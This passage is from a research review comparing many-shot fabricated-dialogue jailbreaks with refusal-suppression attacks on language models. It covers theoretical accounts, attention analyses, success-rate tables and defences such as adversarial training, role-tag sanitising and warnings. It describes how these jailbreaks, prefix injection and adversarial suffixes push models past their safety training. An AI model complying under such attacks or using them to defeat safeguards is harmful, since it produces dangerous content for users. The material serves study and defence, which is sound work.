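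The position of the exchange also mattered a great deal. On Llama, the exchange reduced the success rate from 63.5% to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% when placed in the middle. If the effects of examples added up, as they do in the straight-line formula, all three positions would work equally well. A simpler explanation is that the most recent exchange has the most influence on what the model writes next. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by putting a harmless exchange in the same place to see whether any interruption would have the same effect.

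### Where the accounts disagree

The power law and the simple Bayesian law differ most clearly on the effect of stronger safety tuning. Suppose tuning lowers a model's initial chance of complying from one in a thousand to one in a million, which doubles its negative log-probability. Under the simple Bayesian law, where every example counts equally, the number of examples an attacker needs roughly doubles, from 10 to 20. Under a power law with no floor and α = 0.5, it quadruples. It also quadruples, from about 100 to 400, under a Bayesian law that discounts later examples with d = 0.5. The two laws can therefore behave very similarly once later examples count for less, which helps explain why fits to average curves have not separated the two approaches. The fine-tuning account gives no figure because it does not specify the step size.

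Repeating a single example is another way to test these explanations. In Arora and colleagues' derivation, each identical copy counts as new evidence. In the induction-head model, repetition leaves no noise for averaging to reduce, so further copies help only by drawing attention away from the start of the text. Real fine-tuning on one example would bring smaller and smaller gains as the model learned it. The evidence so far is mixed. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, repeating one harmful exchange failed on Qwen 7B but worked on Llama 70B. Those prompts also contained an override instruction, which makes them a poor test of examples alone.

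None of the accounts in its simple form explains why the order of the examples matters. Dai and Patel raised compliance just by putting the harmful examples last, but reordering the examples does not change the averages in the induction-head model and the straight-line formula, or the product of odds in Bayes' theorem. A real sequence of training steps can depend on order, because each step starts from weights that the earlier ones have changed. The fine-tuning account might therefore explain the result, but only without the approximation on which Chen and colleagues base it.

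## Is a fabricated dialogue an implicit form of refusal suppression?

The power law and the Bayesian and fine-tuning accounts describe how examples change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues propose a reason this change should override safety training. They argue that a fabricated dialogue uses examples to put a model in the same conflict as a list of rules against refusing. If so, the two attacks exploit the same weakness, and fixing it should help against both.

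### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A jailbreak works by forcing a model to choose between two replies that its training penalised, a harmful answer and a failure to follow instructions.
2. Refusal suppression forces this choice with rules, which make an ordinary refusal an act of disobedience.
3. A fabricated dialogue forces the same choice without rules, because it shows an assistant that follows every instruction.
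4. Each added example makes the pattern more compelling, until breaking it costs more than giving a harmful answer.

The first two steps come from the competing-objectives account in *Jailbroken*. For the last step, Ma and colleagues cite Anil and colleagues' finding that attacks succeed more often with more examples.

Developers penalise replies during training, but nothing penalises a model while it answers a prompt. At that point, a reply can be "costly" only in the sense that training has made it improbable. Saying that refusing now "costs" more than complying therefore restates that the model will probably comply, without explaining why.

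A rough breakdown, which Ma and colleagues don't give, turns the claim into something testable:

log-odds of compliance = push from instructions + push from the text's pattern − push from safety training

Suppose the three terms start at 2, 0 and 6. The log-odds of compliance are then 2 + 0 − 6 = −4, and the model complies about 2% of the time. Examples could make the odds even by raising the first term to 6, raising the second to 4, or lowering the third to 2. Ma and colleagues argue that examples raise the first term. The success rate depends only on the total, so we can't tell from it which term changed.

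*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also classifies in-context attacks under competing objectives, and describes their prompts as containing secondary objectives that confuse the model. This classification leaves the same question open.

### Adding approval and correction

If a fabricated dialogue works by emphasising instruction following, more emphasis should strengthen the attack even when the number of examples stays the same. Ma and colleagues tried two ways of adding emphasis. In one, the invented user thanks or praises the assistant before asking the next question. In the other, the invented assistant refuses, the user objects, and the assistant then gives the harmful answer.

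The table shows success rates on Llama 3.1 8B, as judged by Llama-Guard-3. The last row is for a different change, in which an automated search chose the mix of topics in the examples to suit the topic of the request.

| Dialogue | AdvBench, 32 examples | AdvBench, 64 | AdvBench, 128 | HarmBench, 32 | HarmBench, 64 | HarmBench, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.9% | 45.0% | 41.9% | 38.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% |
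| With approval | 46.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% | 43.5% | 50.3% | 44.0% |
| With corrected refusals | 40.6% | 46.9% | 45.8% | 41.0% | 47.8% | 43.0% |
| With both | 50.0% | 57.3% | 51.0% | 45.5% | 56.3% | 48.5% |
| With chosen topics | 43.1% | 53.3% | 48.3% | 43.8% | 47.3% | 45.5% |

With 32 examples, approval raised the AdvBench rate from 32% to 46%, about as much as doubling the number of examples did. Corrected refusals raised it to 41%.

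These figures slightly overstate the success of the modified attacks, because Ma and colleagues tried four placements for the added turns (in the first examples, the last, all of them or a random subset) and reported the best. Choosing the best of four equally good variants would add roughly two points on a test of 520 requests. The 14-point gain from approval is far too large to be explained by this selection. But with 64 examples, corrected refusals added only 10 successes out of 520, about what selection alone could produce.

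The size of the gains isn't distinctive either. Changing only the topics raised the rate by 11 points with 32 examples, although this didn't emphasise instruction following. An attacker can apparently strengthen a fabricated dialogue in several unrelated ways.

Ma and colleagues report separate results for approval and correction only on Llama 3.1. For the other four models, they report only the combined effect of all three changes. With 32 examples, the combined attack raised the AdvBench rate from 48% to 73% on OpenChat 3.6 and from 3% to 13% on OLMo 2, but only from 32% to 38% on GLM-4 and from 9% to 12% on Qwen 2.5. Unless the changes worked against each other, approval and correction can't have had much effect on GLM-4 or Qwen 2.5.

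### Are the added turns implicit?

In the correction turns, the user complains about the refusal and tells the assistant to answer again, often with a reminder to follow the instructions carefully. Because these turns contain instructions, a dialogue that includes them is a hybrid of the two attacks.

The best reply is that the approval turns contain no commands and had the larger effect. But approval isn't quite the same as another example, because a user who praises harmful answers has shown a preference, and a model trained to please users might treat that much like a request. The experiment therefore shows that feedback strengthens a fabricated dialogue, but it is less informative about dialogues without feedback.

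A neutral remark of the same length and in the same place would have been a useful control, as would praise for harmless answers. If approval strengthens instruction following in general, praising an assistant for a good soup recipe should also make it more likely to comply with a harmful request. If only praise for harmful answers has this effect, the model is learning something narrower than a general tendency to follow instructions.

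One of the paper's defence tests casts further doubt on the role of correction. Ma and colleagues put a single refused request at the start of the prompt, with no correction after it. On a set of 50 requests, the attack's success rate with eight examples rose from 2% to 10%. They see this as more evidence that refusals in the dialogue can help the attacker. However, the assistant never gives in to that request, so the refusal breaks the pattern of obedience that is supposed to make the attack succeed. The rise amounts to four requests and could be due to chance.

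### The attention analysis

Ma and colleagues also looked for the emphasis inside the model. As a language model reads a token, each attention head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to one. They averaged these shares over all heads and layers of Llama 3.1 8B and split the prompt into segments, one for each example and one for the final request. The attention that segment i gives to segment j is then

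S(i, j) = (total attention from tokens in i to tokens in j) / (number of tokens in i)

and the reference score of segment i is the share that goes to all earlier segments:

R(i) = 1 − S(i, i)

If the tenth example has a reference score of 0.8, then on average its tokens place 80% of their attention on the first nine examples and 20% on the tenth.

Ma and colleagues take higher scores as a sign that the model focuses more on the pattern of following instructions. In a prompt with 32 examples, the score rose from one example to the next and levelled off near the 24th, with a dip around the 27th. Approval raised the score of the final request and of every example after the first. A corrected refusal at the start caused a sharp rise in the second segment, which faded over later segments.

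The rise and plateau are weak evidence for this, because a model that paid no special attention to anything would produce them too. Suppose that all segments are equally long and every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. The reference score is then approximately

R(i) ≈ (i − 1) · ln(i / (i − 1))

which gives the following values.

| Segment | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
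|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 69% | 86% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

The score climbs quickly and then flattens simply because later segments have more text before them. Thirty-two harmless segments, such as soup recipes, would give the same curve. Real attention isn't spread evenly, but its best-known bias also inflates the score, because many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and that token belongs to the first segment.

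The comparison between the plain and modified dialogues is better evidence, because evenly spread attention can't easily explain why approval raises the score at the same position in the prompt. But thanks and praise refer to the answer just before them, so a model has to attend to that answer to interpret them. The corrected refusal has a similar problem. The first question and the refusal form one segment, and the correction and the harmful answer form the next. Because the answer is in a different segment from its question, attention to the earlier segment should jump whether or not the model has learned anything about obedience.

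### Attention to the request itself

All of this evidence is correlational. To show that attention to earlier examples causes compliance, a researcher would have to change the attention and see whether the model's answers change. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) came closer to such a test in *Attention Slipping*, though they measured attention to the harmful request, not to the examples.

They measured the attention that the request receives just before the model starts its reply, divided by what it receives without a jailbreak. They tested many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that rewrites a template around the request, and one that adds an optimised suffix, often a meaningless string. In each attack, they replaced between none and all of the text around the request with a placeholder. When they kept more of the original text, attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. This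 held for all three attacks on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters.

A meaningless suffix also draws attention away from the request, even though it shows no assistant following instructions, so the shift can't be specific to fabricated dialogues. The shift also fits a different explanation from the one Ma and colleagues give. Attention shares add up to one, so tokens in the final segment that attend more to earlier examples must attend less to the request. The model might then comply because the pattern influences it more, or because it detects less of what makes the request harmful. In the second case, the push from safety training in the breakdown above would have fallen while the push from instructions stayed the same.

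Hu and colleagues then sharpened the model's attention, so that tokens that already received a lot of it received even more. On a collection of jailbreak prompts that had all worked, the success rate fell to 75% on Mistral 7B, 53% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 47% on Llama 3.1 8B and 28% on Gemma 2 9B. This is some evidence that the distribution of attention affects whether a jailbreak succeeds. But the collection mixed four kinds of attack. Sharpening can also concentrate attention on the examples as easily as on the request, which the researchers acknowledge, though they suggest that this would make the attack less effective too.

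### Does more success with more examples imply a conflict?

Ordinary in-context learning also predicts that success rises as examples are added. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when they tested a pretrained model on harmless question sets. Safety training did not counteract the examples in that test, so the effect of examples can grow without any conflict between objectives.

Ma and colleagues could reply that the two explanations are compatible. In-context learning would explain how the model picks up the pattern, and the conflict with safety training would explain why a tuned model needs so many examples before it complies. They could add that approval raised the success rate without any added examples, which a theory based only on the number of examples doesn't predict.

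The Bayesian account can absorb both points. The conflict with safety training becomes a low prior, and some examples can count for more than others. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* defines an example's strength as

log [ P(example | harmful mode) / P(example | safe mode) ]

and predicts that stronger examples make an attack more successful. A user is more likely to thank an assistant that answers than one that refuses, so an exchange followed by thanks is stronger evidence of an assistant that complies. No appeal to the cost of disobedience is necessary.

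A preliminary experiment by Ma and colleagues doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. They shuffled the examples in 30 successful many-shot prompts, and most of the prompts still worked on Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. Shuffling changes neither the unbroken pattern of compliance nor the total evidence in the simple Bayesian formula.

Harmless examples are a harder problem for the thesis. Dai and Patel found that adding them lowered compliance with harmful requests on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. If the dialogue worked by emphasising instruction following, harmless examples should weaken refusals too, because an assistant that explains how to boil an egg follows instructions just as faithfully as one that explains how to pick a lock.

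The natural way to make the thesis consistent with the evidence is to say that only harmful examples show an assistant putting instructions above safety, since answers about eggs involve no conflict between the two. But this changes what the model is supposed to learn. It would be inferring how this particular assistant resolves such conflicts, which is very close to the Bayesian account, in which the model infers from the examples what kind of assistant is speaking.

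The combined attack succeeds less often on Llama 3.1 with 128 examples than with 64, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that each example makes refusing harder. Weak long-context ability or targeted safety training could explain the drop, but then the number of examples is a poor measure of how strongly the pattern influences the model.

### Instruction following or text continuation?

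The original account of competing objectives is broader than the version Ma and colleagues use. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt wrote that both pretraining and instruction tuning can penalise a refusal. After a hundred compliant answers, another compliant answer is a likely continuation of the text, even for a model that has never learned to follow instructions. In the breakdown, the examples would strengthen the push to continue the text's pattern.

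Research on harmless tasks gives some support to this alternative. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared how models work out a task from examples and from instructions. For instance, a prompt can give a few pairs of countries and capitals, or it can tell the model to name a country's capital. For each kind of prompt, the researchers identified the 20 attention heads whose outputs contributed most to the right answer. They summed the average outputs of those heads to make a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations on another prompt can make the model do the task.

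The two sets of heads were mostly different, sharing 4 of 20 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 of 20 in Llama 3.2 3B, both before and after instruction tuning. Function vectors from examples worked well in pretrained models, while those from instructions generally worked much better after tuning. In the OLMo 2 family, the instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning. Davidson and colleagues conclude that learning from examples is probably more basic to language models, and that later training adds a partly separate way to infer a task.

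If the same division holds for attacks, a list of rules would depend mostly on what a model learned in instruction tuning, and a fabricated dialogue mostly on what it learned in pretraining. The two attacks would then counteract safety training through different mechanisms.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The roughly 50 tasks were simple and had short answers, and none involved a refusal. The separation was also incomplete, since the heads that mattered for instructions played a minor part in learning from examples. A fabricated dialogue in chat format also differs from a bare list of pairs because its questions are requests to an assistant, so they may engage both mechanisms.

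Even if the examples work through text continuation, Ma and colleagues could still appeal to the wider theory of competing objectives, because a fabricated dialogue would still set one product of training against another. But their closer comparison with refusal suppression would fail, because refusal suppression relies mainly on instruction following.

Researchers have made little progress in measuring the objectives directly. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tried to find a direction for helpfulness in the activations of Vicuna 13B, to see whether jailbreaks push it high enough to outweigh the harm that the model detects. They found that helpfulness tended to fall as harmfulness rose, but couldn't tell how jailbreaks changed the balance between the two. They also warn that many-shot attacks, which they didn't test, may work quite differently.

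### What each account predicts

Success rates alone don't separate the explanations, so researchers need conditions in which the explanations predict different results. One is a dialogue in which the assistant refuses every harmful request, the counterpart of the inverted rules from 2023. This test requires a model that sometimes complies with harmful requests sent without the dialogue, since otherwise the dialogue couldn't lower its compliance rate.

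Nearly every account allows for some increase in attack success when explicit rules are added to the examples, so an increase alone does little to distinguish between them. The more useful evidence is how the benefit of the rules changes as the dialogue gets longer.

Pretrained models are a clearer test of whether the attack needs instruction tuning. They seldom refuse, so a researcher would have to measure the probability of a compliant answer instead of counting refusals. Arora and colleagues' fits suggest that harmful examples affect the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is evidence against the narrow form of the thesis. However, the fitted efficiency of learning on harmful requests more than doubled after tuning, so instruction following might add to an existing effect, though the Bayesian law fitted those requests poorly.

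In the table, "implicit competing objectives" means the version based on instruction following. If the objective is text continuation instead, the attack should work on pretrained models. "Task inference" is the Bayesian account, and "long-context weakening" is the idea that safety training loses its effect in long prompts, regardless of their content. The entries follow from the simplest form of each account.

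| Test | Implicit competing objectives | Task inference | Implicit fine-tuning | Long-context weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted examples, in which the assistant refuses | The conflict disappears, and compliance returns to about the plain-request rate | Compliance falls below the plain-request rate as refusals accumulate | Compliance falls below the plain-request rate, as after training on refusals | Compliance rises as much as with compliant examples of the same length |
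| Examples combined with explicit rules | Both add to the same push, so rules can replace some of the examples | Rules count as further evidence, so fewer examples are enough | No definite prediction, because rules are not question-and-answer pairs to train on | Rules help more as the prompt gets longer, even if the rest is filler |
| Base models without instruction tuning | Examples have little effect | Examples work, and fewer are needed because the prior is higher | Examples work, as fine-tuning would | Length has little effect, because there is hardly any safety training to weaken |
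| Internal representations | Examples and rules strengthen the same instruction-following signal, while the request still registers as harmful | A signal for the expected behaviour grows with the evidence from examples | Activations move in the same direction as after real training on the examples | Signals of harm and refusal fade with length, even with filler |

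## Do the two attacks differ across models, in combination and under defences?

If a fabricated dialogue and a list of rules against refusing exploit the same weakness, a model that resists one should usually resist the other, and a defence against one should help against both. Two research groups have tested something close to both attacks on the same models and requests. The evidence on combined attacks and defences is less direct, because most of it concerns fabricated dialogues alone.

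### Success rates on the same models

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested 30 attacks in 2023, including few-shot JSON, which put a few harmful questions and answers before the request. (JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data.) Ball and colleagues later used 352 harmful requests to test this attack and refusal suppression on four open models. The last column of the table covers an attack that demanded JSON output but contained no examples.

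| Model | Refusal suppression | Few-shot JSON | JSON output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 53% | 34% |
| Claude v1.3 | 16% | 0% | 9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 84% | 93% | 26% |
| Vicuna 7B | 72% | 98% | 72% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 47% | 87% | 38% |
| MPT 7B | 32% | 99% | 70% |

Few-shot JSON did better on five of the six models, but its prompt contains more than demonstrations. It has a cover story about building a dataset, gives explicit instructions about the answers, and tells the model to reproduce the examples before completing the last entry, which is the real request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt describe the attack as a mixture of style injection and prefix injection. Any of these features could be responsible for its success.

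The last column is only a partial control. On MPT 7B, the demand for JSON succeeded 70% of the time without any examples, so the format could account for much of the 99%. On Vicuna 13B it succeeded only 26% of the time, so the format alone can't explain the 93%. But the control also limited each line of output to four words and lacked the cover story and the instructions, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure what the examples contributed.

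The scoring may also have inflated some of the rates. Ball and colleagues used two language models as judges, and a reply to few-shot JSON is supposed to start by repeating harmful examples from the prompt. A judge could count such a reply as harmful even if the model never answered the final request. When the researchers read replies to a different attack, they found a similar scoring error. Qwen had often just repeated the harmful question. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt labelled their replies by hand, so their figures are less likely to have this problem.

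### Does the reversal on Claude point to two mechanisms?

On Claude v1.3, refusal suppression worked on five of the 32 requests and few-shot JSON on none. If the two attacks were equally effective, a five-to-zero split would occur about one time in sixteen, so the reversal could be due to chance.

If it is real, it rules out only the simplest version of a shared mechanism, in which each attack has the same strength against every model and models differ only in how strong an attack must be to succeed. Developer Mode, a popular role-play prompt, had the same success rates as few-shot JSON, 53% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attribute the success of both Developer Mode and refusal suppression to competing objectives, and they attribute Claude's resistance to Developer Mode to training against harmful role play. Two attacks attributed to the same cause can evidently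 still rank differently on different models, because developers train against particular kinds of prompt.

The comparison also depends on the number of examples. Refusal suppression uses a fixed set of rules, but an attacker can make a demonstration dialogue as long as the context allows. When Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, the demonstration attack almost always failed with 16 examples but often succeeded with 205. A test with only a few examples can therefore make this attack look much weaker than refusal suppression on a model where a longer dialogue would succeed.

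In 2023, examples worked on the OpenAI model, while refusal-suppression rules worked on the Anthropic model. More recent results suggest that this pattern has reversed, though they come from separate studies. On GPT-4o, refusal suppression worked on more than a third of requests in Luo and Han's study, while He and Li's attack with 256 examples never succeeded. Refusal suppression barely helped on Claude Sonnet 4, but the 256 examples worked on about two thirds of requests to its successor, Sonnet 4.5.

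These studies used different requests, judges and numbers of tries, and filters may have affected the results, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that a system can resist either attack while remaining open to the other. The more effective attack has differed between developers, probably more because of which prompts each developer trained against or filtered out than because of any fixed difference in how the attacks work.

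### Rules that don't mention refusal

Besides refusal suppression, Ball and colleagues tested a second list of rules in the same layout. These rules restricted punctuation and word length and did not mention refusing.

| Model | Rules against refusing | Rules about style |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 84% | 84% |
| Vicuna 7B | 72% | 84% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 47% | 86% |
| MPT 7B | 32% | 83% |

This is close to the neutral control missing from the 2023 comparison with inverted rules, though not perfectly neutral, because a limit on word length makes a model's usual refusal hard to write. If the ban on refusal phrases were the main reason these lists work, the list with the ban should have done at least as well as the list without it, but it did far worse on Qwen and MPT.

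One possible reason is that explicit rules against refusing also act as a cue that the request is harmful. Another is that any strange constraint takes the prompt outside what safety training covered, which would be mismatched generalisation. In either case, the result of comparing examples with "explicit instructions" depends heavily on which instructions the researcher picks.

### Adding a second jailbreak to the examples

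Anil and colleagues combined many-shot jailbreaking with what they call a competing-objectives attack, and tested the combination on Claude 2.0 with requests about illegal or regulated goods. It produced harmful answers more often than many-shot jailbreaking alone at every number of examples they tried.

The second attack supplied the first words of the model's answer and was not refusal suppression. The main text illustrates it with an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase, which would make it prefix injection. According to the appendix, though, the researchers added a compliant opening, in the assistant's voice, to every example and to the final request. This is closer to a prefill than to an instruction the model could follow or ignore.

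This limits what we can learn from the experiment about explicit instructions, but it still provides evidence about how examples work. According to the 2023 account, refusal suppression works by changing the first few words of the reply, after which the model tends to continue. If examples worked only that way, they should add little once the prompt supplies those words. But Anil and colleagues describe the benefit of the combination as a shorter dialogue for the same success rate, so the attack still depended on examples. Examples must therefore do more than change the opening, perhaps by making the model less likely to stop and refuse after an agreeable start.

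Anil and colleagues don't give a fitted intercept or exponent for the combined attack. In a later section, they write that combining jailbreaks can lower the intercept, which would sharply reduce the number of examples an attacker needs, but this is their interpretation. The opening could have changed both the starting difficulty and how much the model learned from each example, because it appeared in the examples as well as in the final request. Adding it only to the final request would have made these effects easier to separate.

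Other combinations also made the attack more successful. In the team's separate run on the HarmBench test set, the plain attack with 128 examples succeeded on 31% of requests. Wording the requests in the style of other jailbreaks raised this to around 40%.

### Why a stronger combination doesn't mean two mechanisms

Even if adding rules to examples makes an attack stronger, this doesn't show that rules and examples work differently, because in the breakdown of log-odds given earlier, compliance depends on a total. A second attack increases that total whether it raises the same term as the first or a different one.

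The percentages can mislead as well. Suppose each attack adds 2 to the log-odds of compliance.

| Attack | Success on a well-defended model | Success on a weakly defended model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50% |
| Either one alone | 12% | 88% |
| Both | 50% | 98% |

On the first model, the attacks seem to reinforce each other, since each gains 10 points alone but together they gain 48. On the second model, they seem largely redundant. The mechanism is the same in both columns, and only the starting point differs.

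Real combinations are no easier to interpret. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt combined refusal suppression, prefix injection and Base64 in one prompt. It succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-4 and 66% with Claude, compared with 34% and 38% for the best of the three techniques alone. Prefix injection alone failed completely on Claude, and two of the three techniques are supposed to exploit the same conflict.

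A shrinking benefit from combining attacks isn't decisive either, because it may have a cause other than a shared weakness. Anil and colleagues combined examples with an adversarial suffix, a string of text that a search program had optimised to make models comply. The suffix raised the probability of a harmful answer dramatically when there were no examples, and much less when there were many. This was probably because the suffix was sensitive to its position in the prompt. When the researchers optimised a suffix for prompts that already contained ten examples, its effect no longer depended strongly on the number of examples.

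A more informative test would use a model on which adding examples no longer raises the success rate, such as GLM-4, where the rate stayed at about a third from eight examples to 128. If adding rules against refusing made many of the requests that had still failed succeed, the rules would have to have an effect that more examples can't produce.

### Training on the attack

We can also compare the attacks by testing them against defences, because a defence that blocks one mechanism should leave a different one intact. The most obvious defence is to train the model on the attack.

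Anil and colleagues first measured how ordinary safety training changed the attack's power law. They tested supervised training, in which the model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for them. The intercept rose but the exponent did not fall, so the attack needed more examples, but each doubling of their number still helped about as much. They found that reinforcement learning's tendency to make the model's probabilities more extreme explained only a small part of the intercept's rise.

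They then trained models on the attack itself. The supervised version used dialogues with 1 to 10 examples, covering all eight combinations of harmless and harmful earlier questions, earlier answers and final questions. The model learned to give a harmless final answer in every combination. For the reinforcement learning version, they added attacks with up to ten examples to the training mix of a smaller Claude model. In both versions, the intercept rose again and the exponent barely changed. There was no qualitative difference even when attacks made up half of the training mix.

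Anil and colleagues conclude that such training delays the attack without preventing it. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they evaluated the trained models by the log-probability of fixed harmful answers rather than by success rates. More examples can keep raising that log-probability by teaching the model how such answers are worded, even if the model almost never starts to comply.

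### A training set with imitation role tags

Ackerman and Panickssery reached a more hopeful result on Llama 3.1 8B. They combined training with input sanitising, which removes genuine role markers from user messages. An attacker must then invent substitutes, so half of the attacks in the training set used made-up role tags inside a single user message. The set had about 4,000 items, including ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, and each attack contained 8 to 65 examples.

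The table shows how often the model gave an inappropriate answer after 48 examples (28 for the third set of harmful requests), averaged over two judges. "Tags removed" means the attacker had to use invented tags.

| Test set | No defence | Tags removed | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
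| Harmful requests, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Harmless questions answered with insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Training also flattened the curves. On three of the four sets, the slope became slightly positive, so added examples made a harmful answer slightly less likely. If training had only made the model more likely to refuse by a fixed amount, the whole curve would have shifted without changing direction. The trained model seems to have learned to treat a long run of misbehaviour as a reason to refuse.

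Ackerman and Panickssery think that their training had a larger effect than Anil and colleagues' because it included attacks with invented tags. They write that without those attacks, the model does not generalise beyond its training set. Dialogue length may also explain the difference, since Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested on no more examples than they had trained on.

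On the first set, the slope remained slightly negative after training, and the researchers estimate that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they take to be four times the model's context window. But *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tests the same model on prompts of about 128,000 tokens, so the prediction is testable.

### Why sanitising worked on one model and not another

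Removing role tags greatly reduced harmful answers from Llama, whereas Anil and colleagues found that changed labels, if anything, helped the attacker on Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B was partly too weak to understand the unfamiliar tags. The activations in Anil and colleagues' "banana" and "orange" test indicated that a larger model can work out within a few exchanges which tag stands for which speaker. If model capability explains the difference, removing role tags mainly protects weaker models, which need protection least.

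The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Anil and colleagues changed the labels only in the test with insults, which is also the set where sanitising alone failed to flatten Llama's curve. The slope was −0.013 with both genuine and invented tags. Sanitising did lower the rate of insults from 96.5% to 63.5%, so some disagreement remains. But the striking results came from harmful requests, for which Anil and colleagues reported no test of changed labels.

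Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to help the model recognise that the invented turns weren't its own. They added vectors to its activations that represented either the assistant's role or text the model had written itself. Depending on their strength, the vectors either had no effect on the attack or also disrupted normal learning from examples.

### What the training cost

If the attack relies on the same circuits as useful in-context learning, as Anil and colleagues feared, blocking the attack might also damage that learning. Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model no instructions, only up to 64 examples of a task: labelling each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. The trained model did essentially as well as the original.

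This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task, and the number puzzles in the training set may have protected that kind of learning in particular. An application that depends on examples of legal drafting or medical coding could still perform worse.

The training's other drawbacks were small. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, the average score was 7.85 before training and 7.73 after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In long ordinary conversations, however, judges who saw both replies preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23%. The trained model's replies explained less but were still appropriate.

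The flattened curves and the digit task result suggest that a model can stop learning harmful behaviour from examples while still learning other things from them. This weakens the idea that demonstration attacks are an unavoidable by-product of in-context learning. The results don't show whether the examples had been overriding safety training or changing the task the model inferred, because training could have corrected either.

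### Refusals in the prompt

A defender can also add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues put 20 harmful questions, each with a real refusal from Claude 2.0, before the attacker's dialogue. With 205 examples in the attack, this lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%.

The paper's main text describes these as results on deceptive requests, but its appendix describes 256 questions from all categories. The 61% figure fits the appendix better, since the undefended rate at this length had been 73% for deceptive requests and had averaged 59% across the four categories.

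We should expect a small effect if every example counts as evidence about how the assistant behaves. Averaged over categories, Claude 2.0's rate had risen from 46% with 128 examples to 59% with 205. If each refusal cancelled one compliant answer, 20 refusals would leave the equivalent of 185 examples, and the rate would fall by about three points. It actually fell by seven, but the extra four points amount to only ten answers out of 256. The effect was small because there were ten times as many compliant examples as refusals, not because the refusals were unusually weak evidence.

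They were also in the worst place, since Dai and Patel's harmful examples and the invented refusal in SafeEnd both had more effect near the end of a prompt.

### Warnings and reminders

An explicit warning worked far better on Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues added a paragraph before the dialogue, telling the model that the next question might be a trick and that it could refuse, and a one-sentence reminder after the final question. The attack's success rate with 205 examples fell from 61% to 2%, and it was also low at every other length they tested, down to eight examples.

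The warning asked the model to judge whether the question was harmful and noted that it might not be. If Claude 2.0 followed the warning as intended, it could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after 205 compliant examples, and the examples had mainly stopped it from acting on the difference. This would count against the idea that long contexts simply wear away safety training. But Anil and colleagues left the effect on harmless questions to future work, and a model that refused everything after the warning would have produced the same 2%.

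Ma and colleagues, however, found that a safety reminder did not reduce the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B. With 128 examples, the attack worked on 42% of requests without the reminder and 44% with it.

The position of the text may explain part of this conflict. The warning in Claude's prompt ended with a sentence right after the question, just before the answer. A reminder placed before a hundred harmful exchanges may have much less effect, just as the refusal in SafeEnd had much less effect at the start of the prompt.

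The models also differ. Claude 2.0 was a leading commercial model, and a model of eight billion parameters may be worse at applying a general principle after such a long dialogue. The wording could matter too, since the warning given to Claude described the danger and explicitly permitted it to refuse. A researcher would have to put the same text in the same places in both models' prompts to decide between these explanations.

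The result on Claude matters more than the failure on Llama for the comparison with refusal suppression. A few sentences of instruction outweighed 205 examples, while 20 examples of refusal had little effect. Clearly, a given amount of instruction isn't equivalent to a fixed number of examples. This is consistent with a model handling the two partly through different mechanisms, but also with a single inference process in which a direct statement is much stronger evidence than an example.

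### Do the defences carry over to refusal suppression?

Anil et al. and Ackerman and Panickssery tested these defences only against fabricated dialogues, so their results can't show whether a defence against one attack also protects against the other.

Some defences would be poor tests of whether the two attacks share a mechanism, even if someone ran them. Removing role tags can't do much about refusal suppression, which works in an ordinary user message with no invented turns. Luo and Han's classification of defences includes separate guard models that check the finished exchange. A guard could block a harmful answer however it was produced, so equal success against both attacks wouldn't show whether they work the same way inside the model.

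Ball and colleagues tested one defence against both attacks, subtracting jailbreak vectors from the model's activations, but the fabricated dialogue they used was few-shot JSON, which mixes examples and commands.

Warnings and targeted training would be more useful. A warning directly contradicts refusal suppression, because it permits the refusals that the attack forbids. If a warning worked as well against refusal suppression as against 205 examples, that would suggest that both attacks leave the model able to recognise harm. Training on fabricated dialogues and then testing with rules, or the reverse, would show whether protection transfers. Transfer would be good evidence of a shared weakness, provided that the trained model still answered harmless requests in both formats. A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, as Claude v1.3 and role play show.

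## Do the two attacks change the same things inside the model?

Success rates don't show whether the two attacks work by the same mechanism, but on open models researchers can record the activations during an attack and alter them to see how the reply changes. Ball and colleagues did this for both refusal suppression and few-shot JSON, which mixes a few harmful examples with instructions. They found signs that the two attacks share a component just before the model replies. It is less clear how each attack produces that component, or whether a fabricated dialogue without instructions produces it too.

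### Finding a direction and testing it

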